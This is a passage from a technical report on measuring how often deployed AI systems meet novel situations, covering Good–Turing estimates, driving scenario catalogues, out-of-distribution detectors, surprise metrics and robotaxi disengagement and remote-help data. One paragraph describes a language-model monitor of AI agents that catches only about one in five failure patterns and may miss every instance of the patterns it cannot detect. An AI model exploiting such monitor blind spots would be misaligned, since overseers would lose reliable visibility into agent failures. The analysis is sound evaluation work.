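The abstract calls the figure a Good–Turing estimate, but the methods section says that all the results use plug-in frequencies, so P(x) is the kind's share of the log. A missing kind has a share of zero, so the plug-in estimate at τ = 1 is always zero. For the 10,000-case log, the plug-in estimate at τ = 3 is (120 + 2 × 40)/10,000, or 2.0%, while Good–Turing gives 1.2% + 0.8% + 0.6%, or 2.6%. The plug-in figure for τ equals the Good–Turing figure for τ − 1. Using the plug-in estimate therefore makes the 95% slightly too low, and correcting it would strengthen the finding.

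How finely the situations are sorted matters far more. A kind seen fewer than five times accounts for at most four windows, so with 12 kinds, at most 48 of the 1,674 windows, or under 3%, can be blind. To reach 95%, the finer sorting must have had about 400 kinds or more, although Pal and colleagues don't give the number. Even the 78 kinds of the PAMAP2 data could not have produced more than about 20%. The same windows can therefore give under 3% or 95%, depending on how many steps of tilt and intensity the researchers use. Since they were free to choose those steps, the matching figure from the hospital data is weak evidence.

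The hospital sample is also very small. A diagnosis needs five of the 275 admissions, or nearly 2%, to count as supported. The 95% figure leaves only 14 admissions in supported kinds, so at most two diagnosis codes passed. The records come from PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo*, a 100-patient subset that PhysioNet suggests for workshops and for deciding whether to request the full database. The result shows that 275 admissions are too few to cover the range of diagnoses, and a hospital model trained on far more could have a much smaller blind spot.

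The cases are also not independent. A hundred patients with 275 admissions must include repeat visits, and each PAMAP2 window overlaps the next by half. One climb up a staircase can supply several windows, so a kind may pass the threshold because of a single event. Eriksson's argument about butterflies applies here, with people rather than windows as the natural unit, and we can learn little about how a third person moves from data on two.

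Pal and colleagues call the accuracy formula a ceiling and plot it falling as τ rises. But the formula is a weighted average that holds for any division of the cases into two groups. Raising τ moves kinds from one group to the other without changing any predictions, so it can't make the system less accurate. To calculate a ceiling, they would need a figure for accuracy on blind kinds, and they report none. The formula can also be used to work out accuracy on blind cases from overall accuracy. If a model gets 85% of cases right (an invented figure) and 95% of cases are blind, it must be right on at least 84% of the blind ones. Such a model handles rarely seen kinds well, which would suggest that the sorting is finer than necessary.

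Two of the three researchers also analyzed a much larger log, with very different results. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used about 1.6 million events from a multinational company's purchasing system to work out which steps an AI agent could safely take over. They refined the sorting in stages.

| What defines a kind | Kinds | Events in kinds seen fewer than 200 times | Events in kinds seen fewer than 1,000 times |
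|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Also item type and whether goods must arrive before payment | 190 | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Also value, and whether a person or software acted | 668 | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Also the next step taken | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

With 668 kinds and a threshold 40 times as strict as five, the blind-spot mass is 1.1%. Finer sorting still raises it at every stage, which supports that part of the 2026 finding. The 95% figure does not generalize, because it mostly reflects how small the two logs were for how finely they were sorted.

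### Scenario catalogues for driving

Car industry engineers have tried to settle how finely to sort driving situations by agreeing on a catalogue of scenario types, such as "lane change" or "cut-in" (another car moving into the gap ahead). They then need to know whether the catalogue is complete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random stickers a collector must buy to fill an album.

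Engineers sort recorded drives into scenario types and count each one. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a small probability p and scale the other probabilities down to make room for it. A computer then draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, and repeats this many times. S is the number of draws that was enough to get every type in 95% of the runs. If the real log has more than S scenarios and none is of an unknown type, the engineers call their list of types complete for types with a probability of at least p.

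With p at 1 in 1,000, S was 2,991 for a catalogue of 15 types and 3,001 for one of 45. With p at 1 in 10,000, S was about 30,000 for both. These results are almost exactly 3/p, the rule of three, because the imaginary type is so rare that all the others appear first. The catalogue affects S only if some of its types are about as rare as the imaginary one, or rarer.

The method therefore tests for one undiscovered type of an assumed rarity, p. It doesn't estimate the total probability of all the missing types, which f1/n estimates from the same counts. In one example from Hauer and colleagues, a log of 50,000 scenarios passes with 99% confidence for p = 1 in 10,000. But if a hundred types are each this rare, the log has about an even chance of lacking at least one. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that p is hard to choose, and three of their four example catalogues are fictional. They also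 point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in mountains.

Their results suggested that the number of types hardly matters. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, where they varied the number of types on real data. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes, filmed by drone above German highways, into 64, 128 or 253 types. With p at 1 in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenes for 64 types, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. By this test, 9,841 scenes are enough for 64 types but far too few for 128 or 253.

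These figures should not be applied to ordinary driving, for two reasons. The researchers balanced the data so that about two-thirds of the scenes led to a lane change, far more than in ordinary traffic. The network also assigns each scene to the nearest existing kind, however poor the match, so it can never classify a scene as new.

A catalogue can also reach full coverage by becoming vaguer. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) used the same drone recordings in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They defined ten categories and found that about 75% of all moments belonged to at least one. Adding an eleventh, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised this to 100%. They note that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else, would also achieve 100% and could still miss important information.

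Even a complete catalogue doesn't show how much situations vary within each type. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) described about 2,800 instances of braking by average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. They found that estimating the distribution of these three numbers to a chosen accuracy would take about 800 instances if deceleration is independent of the other two, and about 28,000 if it isn't.

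In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners from several companies said they continually add scenarios to their collections, some drawn from road data and some generated. None reported an established method for deciding when a collection covers enough.

### Choosing the grain

Two situations can be counted as the same kind if the same response is correct in both. By this rule, Koopman's worker holding a stop sign and his pedestrian resting a hand on the pole are different kinds, while a stopped school bus is the same kind in sun and in rain. To see whether a kind is too broad, a team can measure how much the responses within it vary. In the purchasing log, Pal and Bhattacharya found that the next steps after one group of high-value approval changes were about as varied as eight equally likely options. Either the group mixes different kinds of situations, or the correct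 next step is often unclear.

This approach leaves out how a situation looks to the system. A pedestrian in a heavy parka calls for the same response as one in a T-shirt, so the approach would count nothing new when a car trained in summer first encountered people in winter clothes. It also requires someone who knows the correct response, and people often disagree about how a chatbot should answer.

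Splitting a kind wherever the system's error rate differs would catch the parkas, but it takes a lot of data. To distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2% by the usual statistical standards, a team needs about 2,300 cases on each side of the split, and rare kinds never have that many. In the second sensor dataset, Pal and colleagues had five test windows per activity for each device design. Even if the program gets all five right, its true accuracy could be as low as 57%.

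Error rates also apply only to a particular version of the software. Hauer and colleagues describe a lane change into a gap between two cars, in which one version of a system passes too close to another car. A more cautious version never attempts the maneuver, so testers learn nothing about it from the same test. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that each new system needs new test cases. If the kinds of situation also change with every update, the novelty rates of two versions are not comparable.

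Sorting scenes into finer kinds may not improve predictions, either. As Roßberg and colleagues increased the number of kinds from 64 to 253, the scenes within each kind became more alike, but accuracy in predicting the driver's next maneuver stayed at 86 to 87%. They had expected it to improve, and they conclude that nobody yet has a reliable measure for the right number of kinds.

A team can also weight each kind of situation by the harm that a failure would cause, so that splitting harmless situations more finely adds little to the total. In an illustration with τ = 150, Pal and colleagues give falls a weight of 1 and walking a weight of 0.2. Forward and backward falls, with 122 windows each, contribute 0.073 each to the risk-weighted total. Walking, with 307 windows, counts as fully supported and contributes nothing. But the result is sensitive to τ, and at τ = 120 both types of fall would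 also count as fully supported and contribute nothing.

A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) defines a collision as foreseeable if a car meets the scenario more often than a chosen rate per hour, and as preventable if a skilled and attentive driver would avoid it. If other cars cut in twice an hour and the threshold is once in 10,000 hours (both figures are invented), the developer has to deal with all but the most extreme 1 in 20,000 cut-ins.

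Setting a separate threshold for each kind of situation works badly when the distribution has a heavy tail. A thousand kinds that each occur just under once in 10,000 hours together produce almost one event every ten hours. Also, nobody can assign a harm weight to a kind that no one has thought of.

The last option is to report the novelty rate at several grains, as in the purchasing table for blind-spot mass. Readers can then see how much of the result comes from the sorting. But a release decision usually needs one number, and a curve that runs from 0% to 100% doesn't supply it. The order in which the team adds factors also affects the middle of the curve, and Pal and Bhattacharya warn that splitting situations by irrelevant factors can distort the figures.

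Curves are more useful for comparisons. Suppose a company chooses a set of factors and their order before counting, then uses them to sort equally large logs from two cities. If one city's curve is higher at every grain between the extremes, that city has more novelty regardless of which of those grains the company prefers. If the curves cross, the answer depends on the grain, and the company has to justify its choice. Developers who sort chat logs into topics face the same problem.

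## Counting novelty with automatic detectors

Good–Turing works only on cases that someone has already sorted into kinds. Camera images, sensor readings and chat messages arrive unsorted, and a large service produces too many for people to label. A team can instead run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a program that scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags those that score above a threshold. The detector flags some familiar inputs and misses some novel ones, so the share it flags is not the novelty rate. A team that knows how often each error happens can correct for both, but when novelty is rare, it must know very precisely how often the detector flags familiar inputs.

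### From a score to a flag

Most image detectors reuse a classifier trained to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class. The detector treats an image scored at 97% as familiar and one scored at 35% as possibly novel. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one label over the others, not whether any of them applies. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence if the plane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. It may also give low confidence to a photo that contains both animals, even though both are familiar.

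Other detectors measure how far an image is from the training images. The classifier turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features. One common detector finds the center of each class's training images in terms of these features, then scores a new image by its distance from the nearest center. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary little. This method fails if the classifier never learned the features that distinguish the novel images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs, so it gave dogs features similar to those of cats. The detector scored a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

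Density detectors use a generative model, which learns from the training data how probable an image is, and they flag the improbable ones. But a low probability doesn't show that the image came from a different source. Li and colleagues built a model of this type, and as they made it fit the familiar data less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

Every score needs a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% on those inputs. A driverless car also flags its own situation when it requests remote assistance.

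### From the flag rate to the novelty rate

Let π be the novelty rate (r in the harm formula) and q the share of inputs that the detector flags. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of novel inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. Then

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

and solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the TPR is 80%, the FPR is 5%, and the detector flags 6% of inputs. The estimated share of novel inputs is then 1.3%. Of the 600 inputs flagged among 10,000, about 107 are novel and 493 are false alarms. If the FPR is really 5.5%, the estimate falls to 0.7%, and if it is 6%, the estimate is zero.

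An error of half a percentage point is easy to make. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, give the variance of the estimate, which in this notation is

[π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₂ + q(1 − q)/n₃]/(TPR − FPR)².

Here n₁ is the number of known novel inputs used to measure the TPR, n₂ the number of known familiar inputs used to measure the FPR, and n₃ the number of deployment inputs. With 1,000 novel, 1,000 familiar and 10,000 deployment inputs, the 95% interval is 1.3% ± 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with no novelty. Running the detector on more deployment inputs barely helps, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 familiar inputs. Even an unlimited number of deployment inputs would leave ± 1.8 points. To match the ± 0.28 points that Esty's formula gave for 10,000 sorted cases, the team would need about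 90,000 familiar inputs and 90,000 deployment inputs.

Rosin and colleagues met this problem in real data, with a test far more accurate than most OOD detectors. A 2020 study in North Carolina tested 2,973 patients without symptoms for coronavirus antibodies, and 24 of them (0.81%) tested positive. The test had also come out positive for three of 277 blood samples (1.08%) from before the pandemic. At that rate, false alarms alone would produce more positives than the study found. The formula gives a negative number, which Rosin and colleagues reported as 0%, with an interval from 0% to 1.00%. If only one of the old samples had tested positive, the estimate would have been about 0.4%.

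The false-alarm rate can also change after release even if no novel inputs appear. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about familiar images that show several objects. As an invented example, suppose a detector flags 4% of familiar plain photos and 14% of familiar crowded ones. If 10% of the familiar photos are crowded, the false-alarm rate is 5%. If users upload more group photos and that share rises to 15%, the rate becomes 5.5%, and a team that still uses 5% will count the extra false alarms as novel inputs.

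### Novelty that the researchers picked

A team usually has plenty of familiar inputs for measuring the FPR, but measuring the TPR requires novel ones, and the team can collect in advance only those that somebody has already thought of. If the detector flags 6% of inputs and its FPR is 5%, the estimated share of novel inputs is 1.3% at a TPR of 80%, 2.9% at 40%, and 6.7% at 20%. The team can't tell from the formula which TPR applies to the novel inputs that actually arrive.

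The TPR also varies greatly between types of novelty. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines and added a third class for "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognized that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, but did badly on hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they kept only the features that best separated familiar images from one set of novel images. Detection improved for that set and got worse for the others. Rosin and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine called spectrum bias. If the known positives are hospital patients, who tend to have severe disease, researchers will overestimate how many ordinary cases the test catches and so underestimate how common the disease is.

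Without an assumption about the TPR, the flags give only a minimum for the novelty rate. Because the TPR can't exceed 100%, that minimum is (q − FPR)/(1 − FPR), which is 1.05% in the example if the FPR is right. The flags give no comparable maximum, because they don't show how many novel inputs the detector missed.

Using all the data instead of a single flag per input doesn't remove this limit. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) treats deployment data as a mixture,

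F = (1 − ν)G + νH,

where H is the distribution of familiar inputs, G is that of novel inputs and ν is the familiar share. A team has samples of F and H but none of G. From these it can estimate only the largest familiar share that fits the data. This equals the true share if G is "irreducible", which means that no part of the novel distribution is itself a copy of H. Even then, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes, any estimator may converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

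*Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a commercially used monitor, a language model that checks the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. The monitor looks for failures rather than novelty, but the arithmetic is the same. It caught roughly one in five failure patterns and flagged nothing in the main batch, so there were no flags for the formula to scale up. The absence of flags over thousands of turns may not show that failures were rare, because the one-in-five rate applies to patterns, and the monitor may miss every instance of a pattern it can't detect. It would be good evidence if each failure had its own one-in-five chance of being flagged.

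Reviewing real inputs avoids much of this problem. For the 10,000 inputs above, reviewers could read all 600 that the detector flagged and find the 107 novel ones, which puts novelty at 1.07% or more whatever the false-alarm rate. They could then read 1,000 of the unflagged inputs, chosen at random. If three of those are novel, the total for the log is between about 1.1% and 1.9%, a much narrower range than the formula gave. The reviewers would have to read 1,600 inputs in all. They would also need an agreed definition of a kind, so the problem of grain still applies.

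### Tests on more realistic novelty

Researchers have usually tested detectors by training them on one public image collection and treating images from another as novel. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) say in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* that scores on the conventional benchmarks are now too high to separate good methods from bad ones. They built three harder benchmarks, one of them from real-world datasets, and tested recent detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All the detectors had some difficulty, and none was consistently the best.

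Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the detectors missed more than 60% of the novel ones on average, so the TPR was below 40%. The detectors did worse on text. Li and colleagues tested them with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on familiar pairs. The detectors missed over 95% of the novel pairs from one dataset and over 92% from another. On the first dataset, the TPR is no higher than the 5% FPR, so the correction does not work. Larger models improve detection, but slowly. Even with a very large image model trained on internet-scale data, Li and colleagues could not separate the features of some novel images from those of familiar ones, although they gave the program doing the separation examples of both.

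A team can't assume that the detector that did best elsewhere will do best in its own deployment. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, did well when the familiar classes formed compact clusters and worse on ImageNet's broad range of images.

Some widely used systems have no such detector. SpeciesNet, which identifies animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras, was trained on more than 60 million images to recognize about 2,000 classes. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists it among several classifiers that cannot detect animals outside their training distribution, a weakness they share with Dietterich's insect classifier.

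Even a correct flag gives little information about the type of novelty. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on different types of unfamiliar images. The detectors' scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones well, but the scores for the different unfamiliar types overlapped heavily. If flags double in a week, the scores alone may not show whether the cause is a new object or a dirty lens.

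All of these tests use collections that researchers assembled, not novel inputs sampled as they arrive in a running service. They show that the TPR can be low and varies widely, but they can't establish its value for a particular deployment.

### Predicting accuracy in use

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the corrected flag rate to predict a system's accuracy after release. The method applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a rolling window of recent flags to estimate π, here the share of inputs that come from a shifted source. It then predicts overall accuracy by averaging the accuracy on shifted data, weighted by π, and the accuracy on familiar data, weighted by 1 − π. Both accuracies come from labeled test sets, so the method needs no labels while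 it runs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested it on five image datasets. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the TPR and the share of familiar inputs that the detector correctly passes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | What changes | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | Best detector's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | Camera location | 91% | 31% | 89% |
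| NICO++ | Setting, such as grass or water | 94% | 24–27% | 90% |
| Office-31 | Type of camera | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home | Style, such as clip art | 40% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Bowel polyps | Hospital and equipment | 87% | 33–74% | 75% |

Four different detectors ranked first on at least one of the five datasets. To simulate deployment, the researchers built streams of images and replaced a chosen share of batches, from none to all, with shifted ones. Detectors with a balanced accuracy above about 75% usually estimated that share to within 10 percentage points. Predicted accuracy was typically off by 1 to 10 points. When shift was common, this error was far smaller than the error from assuming that test-set accuracy would hold, often by a factor of ten or more.

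When shift was rare, the method usually did no better than the test set, because the test-set figure was already nearly right. In the wildlife example, accuracy falls from 91% to 73% if 30% of images are shifted, so a team relying on the test set would overestimate accuracy by 18 points. If only 1% are shifted, accuracy falls to 90.4%, and the test-set figure is off by 0.6 points, which is less than the method's typical error.

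The simulation was also favorable in that each batch was entirely familiar or entirely shifted. Errors were much larger when the researchers mixed the two. The method also needs shifted test data similar to the shifted data it will meet later. For polyps, accuracy was 74% on one outside dataset and 33% on another. A team that calibrates on the first dataset and then gets half its images from the second will predict 80% accuracy and get 60%.

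Detectors that count novel inputs poorly can still be useful as safeguards. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assigned illustrative costs to missed polyps and to manual checks. Without a detector, the system cost more than having a doctor check every case when more than about 40% of inputs were shifted. With a detector and a doctor called in after each flag, that threshold rose to about 90%.

### Measuring surprise

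An input can look ordinary and still lead to something unexpected, as with the car that has a flat tire. Surprise measures can catch such cases because they compare a model's prediction with what happens over the next second or two. They need no labels, because the later observations serve as the correct answer.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, by the Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), applies this to other road users. A neural network predicts a probability distribution over each nearby vehicle's future positions. The standard measure of surprise, surprisal, is −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives an 80% chance that a car stays in its lane and a 2% chance that it cuts in. Using natural logarithms, the surprisal is 0.2 if the car stays and 3.9 if it cuts in.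 Surprisal is above zero even for the most expected outcome, and for continuous positions it also depends on how finely the researchers divide up the road.

They propose a measure called Residual Information,

log(max P/P(x)),

which compares the outcome with the likeliest one. It is 0 if the car stays in its lane and 3.7 if it cuts in, and it needs no division of the road.

Bayesian surprise measures how much the model's prediction for a given moment changes when new evidence arrives. It can register hard braking before the car's position has changed much, but it also responds to unsurprising evidence. For example, a car on the highway with its turn signal on may be about to change lanes, or the driver may have forgotten to switch the signal off. Learning which is true changes the prediction considerably, although neither outcome was unexpected. The Waymo researchers' other new measure,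 Antithesis, counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely beforehand and have since become more likely.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. They picked both because they were surprising, so the demonstration can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. They also suggest combining surprise with a measure of closeness such as time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed, because drivers often pass close to others on purpose, and an unexpected stop on a parallel road is surprising but irrelevant. In an interview with James (2023), in *Waymo*, Dinparastdjadid said that the company uses surprise to model how quickly an attentive human would respond when a crash is imminent, as a benchmark for its cars.

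*Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested the measures on many more events. Mao looked for risky cut-ins in drone recordings of German highways. Mao tested one classic measure, time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the follower's speed. One method selected cut-ins that left a headway of 3 seconds or less. The other selected cut-ins with unusually high surprise, using thresholds set so that 5% of normal driving exceeds them.

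Headway and surprise selected 941 events in common. Headway alone selected another 275, and surprise alone selected 9. On a hand-labeled sample, headway had an average precision of 0.982, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Antithesis came closest to that, at 0.949. Bayesian surprise scored 0.912, and Residual Information was well behind at 0.781.

Surprise therefore added few events in this test, but the comparison probably favored headway. Mao's example of a borderline event labeled as critical had a headway of 2.7 seconds, just inside the headway method's limit. The prediction model was also much cruder than Waymo's. It projected every car forward at a constant velocity, so it couldn't predict even a routine lane change.

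A count of surprises doesn't measure the novelty rate either. It includes familiar but unexpected events, such as a driver running a red light, and it may miss something novel, such as a Onewheel rolling steadily along the road, if the model predicts only positions. The count also falls when a company improves its model, even if the traffic stays the same, so the company can compare two months only if it scores both with the same version.

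## Self-driving cars: disengagements, remote help and stoppages

Self-driving cars already produce records of moments when a person had to step in, without an extra detector. Safety drivers take over during tests, driverless cars ask remote staff for advice, and some cars stop in traffic and stay there. But counts of these events have the same problem as flags from a detector with unknown error rates, because they include many familiar situations and leave out every novel one that the car handled. Used alone, they give at best a lower or an upper bound on how often the cars meet something new.

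### Disengagements

For more than a decade, California made companies report every disengagement during tests on public roads. Under the legal definition given in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed or because the test driver has to take control immediately to keep the car safe.

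According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The DMV's figures exclude simulations, private roads and other states. They also exclude deployed service, in which a company with a deployment permit carries paying passengers. This is a large gap. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 20 million a year, while Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that uses the DMV's data, puts Waymo's test mileage for 2025 at about 3.3 million.

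Disengagement rates differ widely between companies. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise in the year to November 2020. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology for carmakers, averaged 646 miles in 2025, so its cars disengaged 46 times as often per mile as Waymo's had five years earlier. This gap may not reflect how often the cars met new situations. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies, and The Robot Report pointed out when the 2023 figures appeared that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement.

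Even one company's trend is hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog reports that Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024, and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, give or take 9, so chance does not explain the rise. But we can't tell from the totals whether the streets were less familiar, the software was new, or the company told its drivers to take over sooner.

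The causes that companies report also don't show whether a situation was novel. In an early report that techyes describes, Waymo attributed most of its disengagements to "software glitches". Dozens of others involved unwanted maneuvers, perception discrepancies or reckless road users. These categories describe what went wrong, mostly inside the car, and a perception discrepancy can occur with an ordinary parked van or with something the car has never encountered. Sorting disengagements into novel and familiar would require comparing each one with a reference set.

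Without that sorting, a wide range of novelty rates fits the same total. Takeovers per mile are the sum of two parts:

novel situations per mile × share in which the driver takes over + takeovers per mile in familiar situations.

Nuro's rate of one disengagement per 646 miles does not show how often its cars met novel situations. Hypothetically, it would fit a novel situation every 100 miles with the driver taking over in a tenth of them, or one every 10,000 miles with the driver taking over every time, if the remaining takeovers had familiar causes. Reading the 244 descriptions could establish a minimum. If 50 of them involved kinds of situation absent from Nuro's earlier testing, its cars met a novel situation at least once every 3,150 miles on average. The reports could not establish a maximum, because they leave out novel situations that the car handled without a takeover.

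Companies also choose where and when to test. A team that sends its cars to the streets where they did badly last month will get more disengagements than one that tests on easy roads, so test results may not apply to passenger service. Estimating ordinary chatbot use from red-team attempts has the same problem.

### The measures that replaced disengagements

California's new rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, replace disengagement reports with other measures. In its February announcement, the California DMV said these would give a more precise picture of safety-relevant events. They also close part of the gap in coverage. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV previously knew about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports. Some provisions take effect later than others, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,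 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| New measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so a person has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving | Testing and deployment |
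| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles traveled | All miles driven | Testing and deployment |

The change has both benefits and drawbacks for measuring novelty. Regulators now get data on events and miles from deployed cars, which they need to calculate any rate that applies to passengers. But the old definition counted a disengagement when a test driver took over because the car was about to misjudge an unfamiliar object. Under the new definition, the driver may have nothing to report, because every component may be working as designed.

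The hard-braking reports look the most useful, because each has to include the type of object that the system perceived before it braked. An analyst could count the types that appear only once and use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next hard-braking event involves a type not yet reported. This estimate would leave out novel objects that the car failed to brake for and everything on slower streets. It would also be too low if companies take the object type from the car's fixed set of labels, because the car, like Dietterich's insect classifier, can't assign a label outside that set.

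Immobilization reports include the speed limit, how long the car was stopped, what people tried before moving it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The Assembly's list of required details also includes whether several cars from the same company became stuck at once, which lets an analyst count those stoppages as a single event. The list omits what caused the car to stop.

### Requests for remote assistance

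*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of a situation where a remote assistant's judgment helps one of Aurora's driverless trucks. Requests for such help seem like a natural measure of novelty, since they come from deployed vehicles and arise when the software's confidence is low.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars use remote assistance. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The office argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without this figure. Waymo replied that the figure is a trade secret and that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the system performs. May Mobility replied that companies don't define these measures in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. That objection has some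 force, because a remote operator at Tesla can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, while some requests at Waymo are only to check whether a car is occupied or clean.

Waymo has published enough to put a limit on how much help its cars receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and more than 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week. A week has 168 hours, so

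70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week, and 4,000,000/11,760 = 340 miles per agent-hour.

That is one agent-minute for every 5.7 miles, so even if all the agents were always busy, the cars could have a one-minute session at most about once every 6 miles. The cars drive about 10 miles per ride, including miles without a passenger, so the limit is a little under two minutes of help per ride.

The true amount of help is probably far lower. Waymo staffs for expected demand by city and time of day, and answering within seconds requires some agents to be waiting for requests. Some of the 70 are on a team that deals with collisions, police and towing. If agents spent a fifth of their time on requests (an invented share), the cars would get one minute of help every 28 miles.

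This calculation limits the total time agents can spend on requests, but not the number of requests. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds, and at ten seconds each the same staff could handle about one per mile. It also says that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. If the cars had one session every 28 miles and resolved nine out of ten requests before an agent answered, they would make a request every 2.8 miles, which is more often than the limit for one-minute sessions. Only Waymo's own log can show how often its cars request help.

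Even with that log, a request would not prove that a situation was new. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra safeguard when they could confidently proceed. The car in Austin sent one about a school bus with its signals on, which is a familiar sight. And a car that mistakes something new for something familiar may not send a request.

Motional, a robotaxi company, provides the clearest evidence that requests for remote help depend on the software as well as the street. According to Motional's reply to Markey, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. Drivers in Las Vegas presumably still double-parked, but the cars could now get around such obstacles without help.

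Motional has not released the totals needed to work out how far those interactions fell. For example, 100 interactions in 2022 might have included 90 about obstacles and 10 about other things. If the same amount of driving still leads to 10 about other things, a 6% share means fewer than one is about obstacles, and the cars need far less help overall. If the total is still 100, 6 are about obstacles and 94 about other things, so the cars need just as much help as before, but for different reasons.

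Waymo reports that software improvements have materially reduced requests for remote help per mile. The fall could reflect better handling of familiar scenes, fewer new scenes, or higher confidence in the software's own decisions, justified or not. A falling request rate may therefore reduce the need for remote staff, but it is weak evidence of how often the cars meet novel situations.

The companies could measure how often their cars meet novel situations much better than outsiders can. Ed Olson, May Mobility's chief executive, told Tech Brew that the long tail is so long "you're always encountering new situations". His company keeps a database of its remote interactions and reviews it regularly. To measure how often new situations occur, a team there could sort a random sample of help requests into kinds, using the day as the unit so that a single street fair doesn't count as 50 events.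 The team would also need a random sample of driving without requests, to find novel situations in which the car didn't ask for help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some at intersections. Waymo (2026) gave a detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

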